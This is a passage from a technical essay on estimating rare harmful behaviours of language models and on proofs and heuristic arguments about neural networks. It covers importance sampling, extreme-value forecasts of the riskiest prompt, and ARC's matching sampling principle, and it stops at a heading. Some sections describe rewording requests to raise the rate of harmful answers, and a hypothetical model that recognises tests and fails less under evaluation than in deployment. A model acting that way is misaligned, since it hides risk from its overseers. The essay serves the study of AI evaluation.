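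Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training the proposal. They adjust the model's weights to make the event likelier and penalise departures from the original model's token probabilities. Most of their test events were simple, such as whether a particular token appears anywhere in a short text, because one can work out their true probabilities independently. For GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 128 draws after training typically put 95% of estimates within a factor of 15 of the truth. For events between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even including training. For some more common events, training took more computation than it saved. No one has a comparable way to check estimates for an event such as an agent deleting a company's database, and the method needs a smooth training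 signal that points towards every way the event can happen.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, instead sample whole completions from a tilted distribution,

p_λ(x) = e^(−λφ(x)) p(x)/Z(λ),

where φ(x) is a score for the completion, λ sets the strength of the tilt and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative λ favours high scores. No model writes text from this distribution directly, so the researchers cut an existing completion at a random point and let the original model write a new ending. They then keep or reject the result by a rule under which, in the long run, the completions follow p_λ. Finally they combine samples from several values of λ, estimate the unknown Z(λ) from the samples themselves, and reweight everything back to p.

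Yang and colleagues tested a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, estimating how often it produces text that is very hard to read. Each method generated about 400 million tokens. Plain sampling produced almost no samples in the tail, while tilting reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower. Doubling the length of the run still changed some tail estimates by almost 100%, so they are probably accurate only to the nearest power of ten. The sampled failures were often highly repetitive. One repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times, and the model still assigned it a high probability. Tilting depends on a score that rises gradually towards the event. When Yang and colleagues tried it on the appearance of single tokens, they recorded no hits for events with a probability below about 10⁻⁵.

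### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

These methods hold the prompt fixed and let the answer vary. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) instead estimates the probability of rare outputs from activations over random inputs. In deployment, both the prompt and the answer vary, and the choice of prompt can matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to reword 309 of their requests in 25 ordinary ways each. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such jumps, but plain sampling confirmed the pattern. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of a set of original requests and to 61% of their riskiest rewordings.

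Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst prompt will be among far more prompts than anyone has tested. They call the chance that a prompt x produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, p(x), and convert it to a score

ψ = −log(−log p(x)),

which rises with p(x). Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that describes the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum approaches one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that for ψ it is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then far enough into the tail

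log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is where S = 1/n, which gives

ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a,

and the corresponding elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−ψₙ)). In other words, −log p for the riskiest prompt in n falls as a power of n. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in prompts has multiplied the exponent by two thirds. The forecast is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, for 100,000.

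Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts seeking information about 19 chemical and biological hazards. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel forecasts.

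The forecasts were more accurate for larger probabilities. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku containing a key term, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. The forecasts can also show a danger that is not apparent from any single prompt. If each prompt gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − Π(1 − p(xᵢ)), where p(xᵢ) is the chance of failure on prompt xᵢ. A thousand prompts, each with a one-in-a-thousand risk, therefore have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

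### When the sample stops being representative

Each of these numbers describes a model together with a set of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate random prompts from the vocabulary of a separate model and estimate how often they trigger extremely long or repetitive answers. The estimates varied substantially with the model that supplied the prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer them as a common standard for comparing models, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

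Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and say developers can approximate that distribution with past usage or a small trial release. This approximation is good for a chatbot whose users change slowly, but weaker when a new capability attracts new uses or when attackers change their prompts in response to refusals. Reweighting could correct for a known change in the mix of prompts, but not for prompts missing from the sample.

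A model's failure rate under test can also differ from its rate in use if the model recognises tests. Suppose it never fails on prompts it classifies as tests and fails on 1 in 1,000 of the rest. If it recognises 99% of test prompts and mistakes 1% of real ones for tests, its failure rate is 1 in 100,000 under test and 99 times higher in use. Taking more samples only makes the estimate of the test rate more precise. Importance sampling does not help either, because its weights recover the original model's behaviour on the test prompts, where it fails less often.

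The best statistical reply is to test on real prompts. If the model receives exactly the same text as in deployment, it cannot distinguish the test from real use. This is feasible for single questions but much harder for agents, whose tests need simulated users, files and websites that may look artificial. Angell and colleagues' proposed extension to longer conversations also relies on a simulated user. Testers can look inside the model for signs that it has detected a test, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6, but the statistical estimate then depends on an interpretation of the model's internals.

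Forecasts also assume that whatever produced the ten highest scores will produce the worst case at deployment. In the example where the forecast for 100,000 prompts was 1.7%, suppose that one prompt in 20,000 contains a phrase that makes the model comply every time. A test set of 1,000 prompts would miss the phrase 95% of the time, leaving the fitted line unaffected. The phrase would almost certainly appear among 100,000 real prompts, making the true worst case 100%. Extreme value theory does not rule this out, because it describes what happens far enough into the tail but does not establish whether the test set reaches that far.

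Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They checked forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, because checking more would have taken millions to billions of prompts. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses spans six orders of magnitude. They suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as riskier prompts arrive. This could give warning of a risk that builds gradually, but a phrase that always causes a failure would do so the first time someone typed it.

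## Understanding as a short proof about the model

A proof about a model covers every input in a stated set, so it can rule out a phrase that makes the model fail every time, which testing a sample of prompts cannot do. Some researchers also use proofs to measure understanding. In their view, an explanation of a network is good to the extent that it allows a short proof of a strong claim about the network.

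Under this standard, a program called a verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation produces a low bound, not a misleading one. Researchers can compare two explanations by allowing each the same amount of computation and seeing which gives the higher bound. The comparison does not depend on whether either explanation sounds right. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers arrived at it.

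A proof also does not require choosing an ablation method, because it must hold for even the worst values the unexplained parts could take. Circuits' faithfulness scores are unstable because they depend on that choice.

### From checking everything to proving nothing

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests the idea on small networks. Each proof establishes a lower bound b on a network's average accuracy μ, and its length is measured by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute b. At one extreme, a brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy and takes no insight, but the proof's length grows with the number of inputs. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation. Between the two, shorter proofs tend to give looser bounds,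 and a good explanation of the network should improve this trade-off.

The networks were transformers with a single attention head and no MLP. Each had to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and the networks' accuracy averaged 99.92%.

Each of the four positions can hold any of 64 numbers, so there are 64⁴ = 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences. Running a network on all of them takes about 2⁴⁷ operations (140 trillion), which is feasible. But every extra position multiplies the number of sequences by 64. With 20 positions there are 64²⁰ = 2¹²⁰ sequences, and running the network on all of them would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train the language model GPT-3.

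### What the mechanism saves

The attention head gives larger numbers much more weight, then copies each number to the output in proportion to its weight. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so in the sequence 17, 40, 9, 37, the 40 gets about 40 times the weight of the 37.

Gross and colleagues used this structure to prove that if no single smaller number can make the network answer wrongly, no mixture of them can either. To show that the network is right on 17, 40, 9, 37, they only need to check simpler sequences such as 17, 40, 17, 37 and 9, 40, 9, 37, which contain only the largest number, the last number and one other. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of three numbers, and the proof can reuse many intermediate results. Even shorter proofs use only two numbers at a time and assume the worst case for the rest.

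The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies in all. These are the average results for four of them:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check three numbers at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check two at a time, with an averaging trick | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Check two at a time, without the trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The three-number proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. It also leaves far less unexplained. Brute force treats the network as a table of 2³⁰ separate numbers, one for each of the 64 possible answers to each of the 2²⁴ sequences, while the three-number proof needs only about 2¹⁴ numbers.

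The two shortest proofs in the table differ by one insight. Suppose two parts of a network contribute y and −y to a score, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gives 0 − 10 = −10, as if y could be 0 in one part and 10 in the other. Someone who knows that both parts depend mainly on y can move y's average effect from one part to the other before taking the worst cases, which gives the correct total, 0. In these networks, this doubled the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

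At a given length, proofs that used more insight gave tighter bounds. Bounds of the same kind were tighter for networks that fitted the simplified description more closely. But across all the strategies, proofs that used more insight were shorter and usually gave looser bounds, because every simplification leaves out something about the real network.

The three-number approach also worked for longer sequences, for which brute force is infeasible. In under two minutes, it proved average accuracies of 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty.

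A bound on average accuracy does not rule out rare failures. A proof that accuracy is at least 95.3% leaves about 787,000 four-number sequences on which the network might fail, although the networks fail on about 13,000 on average. The proof guarantees that the network is right on every one of the other 16 million, however often they occur. This guarantee does not cover possible rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, which Gross and colleagues left to future work.

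### Small errors at their worst

The bounds loosen mainly because the simplified network differs slightly from the real one, and a proof has to allow for the largest error those differences could cause. In the networks that find the largest number, the attention scores come from a product of four matrices. Almost all of this product is a single pattern that gives larger numbers more attention. A short proof keeps the pattern and bounds the remainder, which looks like noise.

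For the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, multiplying out the four remainders shows that they change the difference between two attention scores by at most about 1.8. But the shortest proofs have to avoid that multiplication. Multiplying only some of the matrices gives a bound of 5.7, and multiplying none of them, which takes the least computation, gives 97. Across all the networks, switching to the method that takes the least computation cut the average proved accuracy from 67.5% to 31.6%.

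The bound that is quick to compute is so much larger because it ignores cancellation. Imagine 10,000 errors, each of size 0.001. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 10. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. A proof has to use 10 unless it shows that the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable description of why they cancel.

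The problem gets worse with depth, because each layer can magnify the errors it receives. Suppose each layer can at most double the incoming error and add 0.01 of its own. After L layers, the worst-case error is 0.01 × (2ᴸ − 1), which is about 10 after ten layers and over 10,000 after twenty. A guarantee this loose is worthless, even though the actual error may stay tiny throughout.

### Addition, groups and a small language model

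The first follow-up returned to modular addition. Earlier work had described what the MLP in these networks receives and produces, but established what happens in between only by running it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, opened it up in networks that use the "pizza" algorithm to add modulo 59. Yip and colleagues found that the MLP doubles the pizza algorithm's half-angle, w(a+b)/2, by approximating an integral:

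∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is highest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron corresponds to one value of φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve.

The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, which limits how far it can stray from the top of each rectangle. Yip and colleagues used this to bound the error for all inputs at once, in time proportional to the number of parameters. In their main network, the proved error was between 48% and 70% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. Any bound below 100% is informative, but this one is far above the actual error, largely because it would take too much computation for the proof to account for rectangles that are too high cancelling others that are too low.

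Examining the MLP's internals also explained how these networks work when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, where the pizza algorithm's signal almost vanishes. Most neurons have a weak second response at twice their main frequency, which favours the right answer in just those cases.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 input pairs. According to one published explanation, each neuron treats certain families of rearrangements alike. A proof based on this explanation could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. Their own explanation also describes how the neurons work together. A proof based on it guaranteed at least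 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and took about a third of the time needed to check every input pair by brute force.

Their verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of the symmetry in the explanation, a single run is enough to find the margin by which the idealised network scores the right answer above the others on every input. The verifier then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones, and counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than this bound. The count was zero for about half of the networks. Many of these networks turned out not to work as the explanation said, so the proofs had revealed a gap in the explanation.

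Causal tests had been less discriminating. When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated earlier interventions on a network to which the older explanation could not apply, the results still supported it. A tight proof is therefore strong evidence for an explanation. A failed proof is weaker evidence against one, because whoever translates the explanation into a proof may do so inefficiently. The older explanation, for example, was partly right but scored 0%.

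In all of these studies, researchers had to write the proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general recipe based on a crosscoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations of several layers as one shared set of features. The recipe treats each neuron as if a single feature drove it, and bounds the effect of all the others. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the largest feature contribution to a neuron made up on average only 30% of the combined size of all the features' contributions, so the error terms were large. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on features that contribute to the same neuron raised this share to 80%, but increased reconstruction error by 20%. The method gave informative bounds for individual MLP layers, but not for the whole model.

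### Proofs about a neighbourhood

Most research on proofs about neural networks does not try to explain a mechanism. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the standard task. Each problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a condition on the output and a time limit. A program must prove that the condition holds for every allowed input or find a counterexample. For example, it may have to prove that the network gives the same label to all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. A correct answer earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150.

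The winning program, α,β-CROWN, combines two techniques. Bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, the range within which each activation must lie. Suppose an input x is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network outputs

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1).

The first term is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0 and 0.2, so y is at least 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. This is not enough to prove that y always exceeds 0.35. The second technique, branch and bound, splits the problem according to whether an uncertain neuron is on or off. The second ReLU is off below x = 0.5, where y = x, and on above it, where y = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x. Both expressions are at least 0.4 on their part of the range, so y always exceeds 0.35. This proof requires the program to track how each activation depends on x, not just its highest and lowest values.

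Every neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce a billion. Narrower neighbourhoods usually leave fewer neurons uncertain, which is why these programs can be applied to networks far larger than those Gross and colleagues studied. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 problems include aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But a proof about one photograph's neighbourhood does not cover photographs outside it.

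The same programs can check circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, join a network and a proposed circuit into one network with a shared input, then use α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the two outputs stay close for every input in a neighbourhood. In their experiments on image models, circuits that had passed tests on sampled inputs stopped matching the full network after tiny changes to those inputs. Their method keeps a circuit only if the program can prove that it matches.

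### Reasons without proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, concluded from it in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that provable guarantees for large networks are "unworkable as a long-term goal". A proof has to account for every possible interaction between a network's parts, including those unrelated to the behaviour being explained. Most of these interactions are harmless because nothing makes them line up, but it is very hard to prove that nothing does.

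Mathematics has similar cases. About one in ten of the known decimal digits of π is a zero, and there is good reason to expect this to continue, because nothing known about π favours one digit over another. When ARC was writing in 2024, mathematicians considered a proof of this out of reach.

ARC's other examples include the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even, and triples it and adds one when it is odd. Tripling an odd number and adding one gives an even number. If this behaves like a random even number, it can be halved twice on average before the result is odd. Each odd number is therefore about 3/4 of the previous one on average, so the numbers should shrink. This is a reason to believe the conjecture, but it does not rule out an exceptional starting number that climbs forever.

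For natural generalisations of the Collatz problem, mathematicians have shown that no algorithm can answer every case. If every true answer had a proof in some fixed system of rules, an algorithm could answer every case by searching through all possible proofs. So some true answers have no proof in that system, even where there is good reason to expect those answers to be true.

The accuracy of a network with finitely many inputs can always be proved by brute force, but ARC worries that there may be no proof short enough to be useful. One reply is to change the network so that a short proof exists. The slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* list fine-tuning among the possible remedies for accumulating errors. However, the resulting proof would be about the altered network, not the original.

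ARC prefers to keep the explanation and give up the guarantee. In a heuristic argument, we assume that interactions have no structure until someone points some out, and we estimate the errors instead of bounding them. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, this gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. But an estimate can be wrong if the errors are correlated in a way nobody has noticed, whereas a proven bound would still hold.

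## Understanding as a deduced estimate: heuristic arguments and the matching sampling principle

The heuristic arguments that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) prefers to proofs need a default for the interactions in a network that nobody has analysed. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, take theirs from informal reasoning in mathematics and physics. Someone who knows nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related should estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages:

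E[XY] = E[X]E[Y].

If X and Y are each 1 when a given event happens and 0 otherwise, the equation gives the chance of both events as the product of their separate chances. This is only a default, which anyone can overturn by pointing out a connection between X and Y. Neyman's thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls this kind of reasoning deductive estimation. Neyman considers a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao perhaps its closest forerunner.

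### Primes, hashes and the digits of π

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. When Christiano and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but a short heuristic argument suggests it. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², so the expected number of pairs up to N is about N/(ln N)², which grows without limit as N increases.

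The same argument also predicts infinitely many prime pairs x and x + 1. This is wrong, because one of two consecutive numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. For twin primes, the known connections between the two numbers change the estimate much less. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime, while accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes lowers that chance. Together these corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

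An estimate of this kind can therefore be wrong by chance. For example, the uncorrected argument predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four. The estimate can also be wrong because the argument misses a connection that would change the answer completely. The argument's probabilities account only for chance. The argument about x and x + 1 gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many pairs, and nothing in it shows that it has missed a connection.

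The default also works for fixed computations, where nothing is random. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. Sampling could not settle whether any 256-bit input produces all zeros, but the default gives an estimate. If the output bits are unbiased and independent, each input produces all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. If the outputs for all 2²⁵⁶ inputs are also independent of each other, the chance that at least one is all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

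A probability assigned to a fixed fact describes what someone knows about it. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the example of an observer who assigns a 50% chance to the trillionth digit of π being even and a 52% chance to a party winning the next election, and who sees no correlation between the two. That observer should assign a 26% chance to both being true. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* justifies the belief that all ten digits are equally common in π with an argument from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who holds that an imbalance with no reason behind it would be an outrageous coincidence.

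### A program that takes arguments

Christiano and colleagues want to turn this reasoning into a program, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a formally defined quantity Y and a set of arguments about Y, and returns a number. Like a proof verifier, it doesn't have to find the arguments itself. But a proof verifier returns nothing useful until someone supplies a complete proof, while a heuristic estimator returns a best guess even with no arguments.

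Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, use square roots to illustrate how they want a heuristic estimator to behave. The quantity to estimate is the sum of 20 digits, the sixth after the decimal point in each of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each digit is treated as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so its average is 4.5 and the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A calculation then shows that the digit for √101 is 5, and the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all 20 calculations, the estimate is 78, which is the exact sum.

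In real problems, the arguments interact. The 2022 paper estimates the probability that some fourth power is the sum of two other fourth powers. Counting how many numbers have each form, and presuming independence, gives 2.8%. Checking one small case by hand lowers this to 2.3%. Any solution can be multiplied up into larger ones, so the cases are not independent, and allowing for this gives 1.4%. Accounting for the uneven spacing of fourth powers raises the estimate to 1.7%, and accounting for their remainders after division by 5 raises it to 2.2%. Fermat proved that there are no solutions. The counting argument does far worse for cubes, where it gives a probability of 1 although no solution exists, because it leaves out the fact that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one.

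Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have:

- It returns the right value for a constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- It respects proofs, so that after a proof that Y is at least 0 it never returns a negative number.
- Irrelevant arguments do not change its estimate.
- Nor does repeating or reordering the arguments.
- It presumes independence when no argument suggests a connection.

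In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. Simple candidates fail. One, for example, always guesses the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that anyone has proved possible. Suppose nobody can prove anything about two bits A and B. The midpoint rule then gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but the four products always sum to 1, because exactly one of them is 1 and the rest are 0.

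Even a good estimator would be vulnerable to a misleading selection of valid arguments, a weakness that proof verifiers lack. Suppose Y is the sum of 1,000 terms, each +1 or −1 with no visible pattern, so the estimate starts at 0. Someone who wants a high answer can show the estimator the calculations for only 100 terms that happen to be +1, and the estimate rises to 100, whatever the true sum is.

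Letting an opponent reply does not always help. If a third of the terms are +2 and the rest are −1, the terms still average 0, but each argument for a high total raises the estimate by 2, while each argument for a low total lowers it by only 1. After 50 arguments from each side, the estimate is 50. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people should be careful with estimates based on untrusted arguments, and that the estimator alone cannot correct for how someone chose them.

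The 2024 paper adds a condition on the errors: nothing already available to the estimator should predict them. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. If Π′ is a smaller set contained in Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The best guess about a later estimate is the current estimate. After the calculation for √101, the estimate is 90.5. The digit for √102 will move it to somewhere between 86 and 95, and the average of the ten possibilities is 90.5. If that average were different, the estimator should already have moved to it. A related condition is that the error must not be correlated with any estimate made from some or all of the same arguments. If it were, adding a multiple of that estimate to the current one would reduce the error.

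These conditions are hard to use in a search for an estimator. They concern G's estimates of its own output, so a programmer could satisfy the first by adding a special case for expressions that contain G, and they barely constrain its estimates of simple quantities. Christiano and colleagues therefore also tried requiring the errors to average out over a stated collection of problems. For one basic problem, estimating the average product of several correlated normal variables, they proved that computing a linear estimator with this kind of accuracy is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, for which no efficient method is known. They left open how to state the condition correctly.

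### Two neurons that are never on together

Turning the presumption of independence into a method for neural networks requires choosing what to track. The simplest version, mean propagation, tracks only the average of each quantity and treats all the quantities as independent.

Let X be a standard normal variable, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that one neuron computes ReLU(X) and another ReLU(−X). The density of X is φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π), and its derivative is −xφ(x). The mean of the first neuron is therefore

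E[ReLU(X)] = ∫₀^∞ xφ(x) dx = φ(0) = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

By symmetry, the second neuron has the same mean. If a later part of the network multiplies the two, mean propagation estimates the average product as

1/√(2π) × 1/√(2π) = 1/(2π) ≈ 0.159.

The true value is 0, because X and −X are never both positive and so at least one neuron is always off. Including this fact in the argument corrects the estimate. The same default would give 0.159 for ReLU(X) × ReLU(X), whose true average is 1/2, so ignoring a connection between neurons can make the estimate too high or too low.

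Covariance propagation tracks how each pair of quantities varies together, using

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

It works through the network one layer at a time and treats each layer's values as jointly normal, which means that their averages, variances and covariances describe them completely. If U and V are standard normal with correlation ρ, then

E[ReLU(U)ReLU(V)] = (1/2π) × [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)].

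The estimate is 0.159 when ρ = 0, as before, 0 when ρ = −1, as for X and −X, and 1/2 when ρ = 1. Including one extra number per pair, ρ, corrects both mistakes. But the ReLU outputs are not normal, since half of them are exactly 0, so treating them as normal in the next layer is another presumption that may need correcting.

A layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs. To save time, an argument can consist of a list of the pairs that matter, with every other covariance set to 0. Christiano and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of X with Y and of Y with Z is 0.9, and nobody has listed the pair X and Z. Then

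E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2.

The negative estimate is impossible because a square cannot have a negative average. X and Z are both strongly correlated with Y, so they should also be correlated with each other. Guessing 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance raises the estimate to 0.42, which is possible. Similar failures occur in cumulant propagation, which extends the method to relations among three or more quantities and which researchers at ARC later used to estimate the average outputs of random networks. For some of those failures, the 2022 paper offers no repair that avoids an exponential increase in computation. Replacing every negative estimate with 0 would make the estimates possible but discard the information that produced them.

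### The principle in full

For several years, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no standard for when a heuristic estimate was good enough. In 2025, Neyman and colleagues at ARC adopted one, called the matching sampling principle. Given a suitable explanation, the estimate should be as accurate as sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

Let M be an architecture and θ a setting of its weights, so that M_θ is a particular network. Write μ for its average output over uniformly random strings of bits, and σ² for the variance of its output. For every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

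1. G(θ, π, ε) takes at most a constant times 1/ε² as long as one run of the network.
2. The error satisfies (G(θ, π, ε) − μ)² ≤ ε²σ².
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions come from sampling. With N = 1/ε² runs, sampling has a mean squared error of σ²/N = ε²σ². A tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs, and G gets about as much time as those runs would take. G may depend on the architecture but has to work for every setting of the weights, so all information specific to the trained network's structure has to come from the weights and π.

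This version has a loophole. The explanation could be just the number μ, which G would copy. This would be short, fast and perfectly accurate, but would explain nothing about the network.

Neyman's remedy is to split the input into a context c and a remainder x, and to ask for the average output over x for a context drawn at random. In a language model, c might be the topic of a request and x its exact wording. Someone has to choose π before c is drawn, and G then has to satisfy

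E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

The left side is the squared error of G and the right side is the error of sampling 1/ε² values of x for each context, both averaged over contexts. Cheating would now require π to contain a table with an answer for each context. A 100-bit context has about 10³⁰ possible values, far too many to list in an explanation about as long as the weights. A table for only a thousand contexts could still fit, so the remedy works only when there are many contexts. But the principle covers every architecture, and an estimator that depended on tables would fail on those with very long contexts.

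The error bound applies to the average over contexts, not to each one, because a context could itself be a computer program that the network runs. An explanation fixed in advance cannot describe the structure of every such program, so G's error may exceed the bound on some contexts.

### How an explanation could replace samples

A network that reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1 illustrates how a deduced estimate could match the accuracy of sampling. Mean propagation estimates the network's average output at 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling would take about 10,000 samples.

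Neyman suggests two kinds of reason for it. One is that parts of the network may share inputs. For example, mean propagation gives "x₁ and x₂ and x₂ and x₃" a probability of 1/16 instead of the correct 1/8 because it counts x₂ twice. If an explanation includes the shared input, G can correct its estimate without running the network.

The other possibility is that only the first ten bits affect the output, and the network happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. A random table of that size often deviates from half by this much, so nothing further needs explaining. The explanation is that the other 90 bits do not matter, so G can get the exact average by running the network on each of the 1,024 combinations.

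If G has time for only 512 runs, it can check half of the combinations and count the rest as 0.5 each. For a random table, its mean squared error is

512 × 0.25/1,024² ≈ 0.00012,

while 512 random samples have an error of 0.25/512 ≈ 0.00049. G's squared error is a quarter of sampling's, which is an improvement but not a dramatic one. When much of a network's behaviour is unstructured in this way, the only way to learn it is to run the network, and this is why the principle promises only to match sampling.

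With enough structure, the gain can be enormous. Suppose that a detector calls an output catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, and that each holds for one random input in a million. If analysis of the network, the detector and the input distribution shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case. Sampling each condition separately would take about three million runs in total, but each estimate would be rough. With a hundred million runs per condition, the typical error would be 10% for each estimate and about 17% for their product.

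This example mixes deduction with sampling, because we deduce how the conditions combine but measure how often each occurs. The estimate also relies heavily on the conditions being independent. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Missing a correlation that barely affects an average can change the estimate of a rare event by orders of magnitude.

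The principle does not require accuracy for events this rare. With a million runs' worth of computation, ε² is 10⁻⁶, and the error bound allows a typical error of √(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹⁸) = 10⁻¹². This is a million times the probability being estimated, so an estimate of 0 would satisfy the bound. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network, including those with little structure, will far outperform it on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. This seems plausible given the examples, but it does not follow from the principle.

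### What "mechanistic" is supposed to exclude

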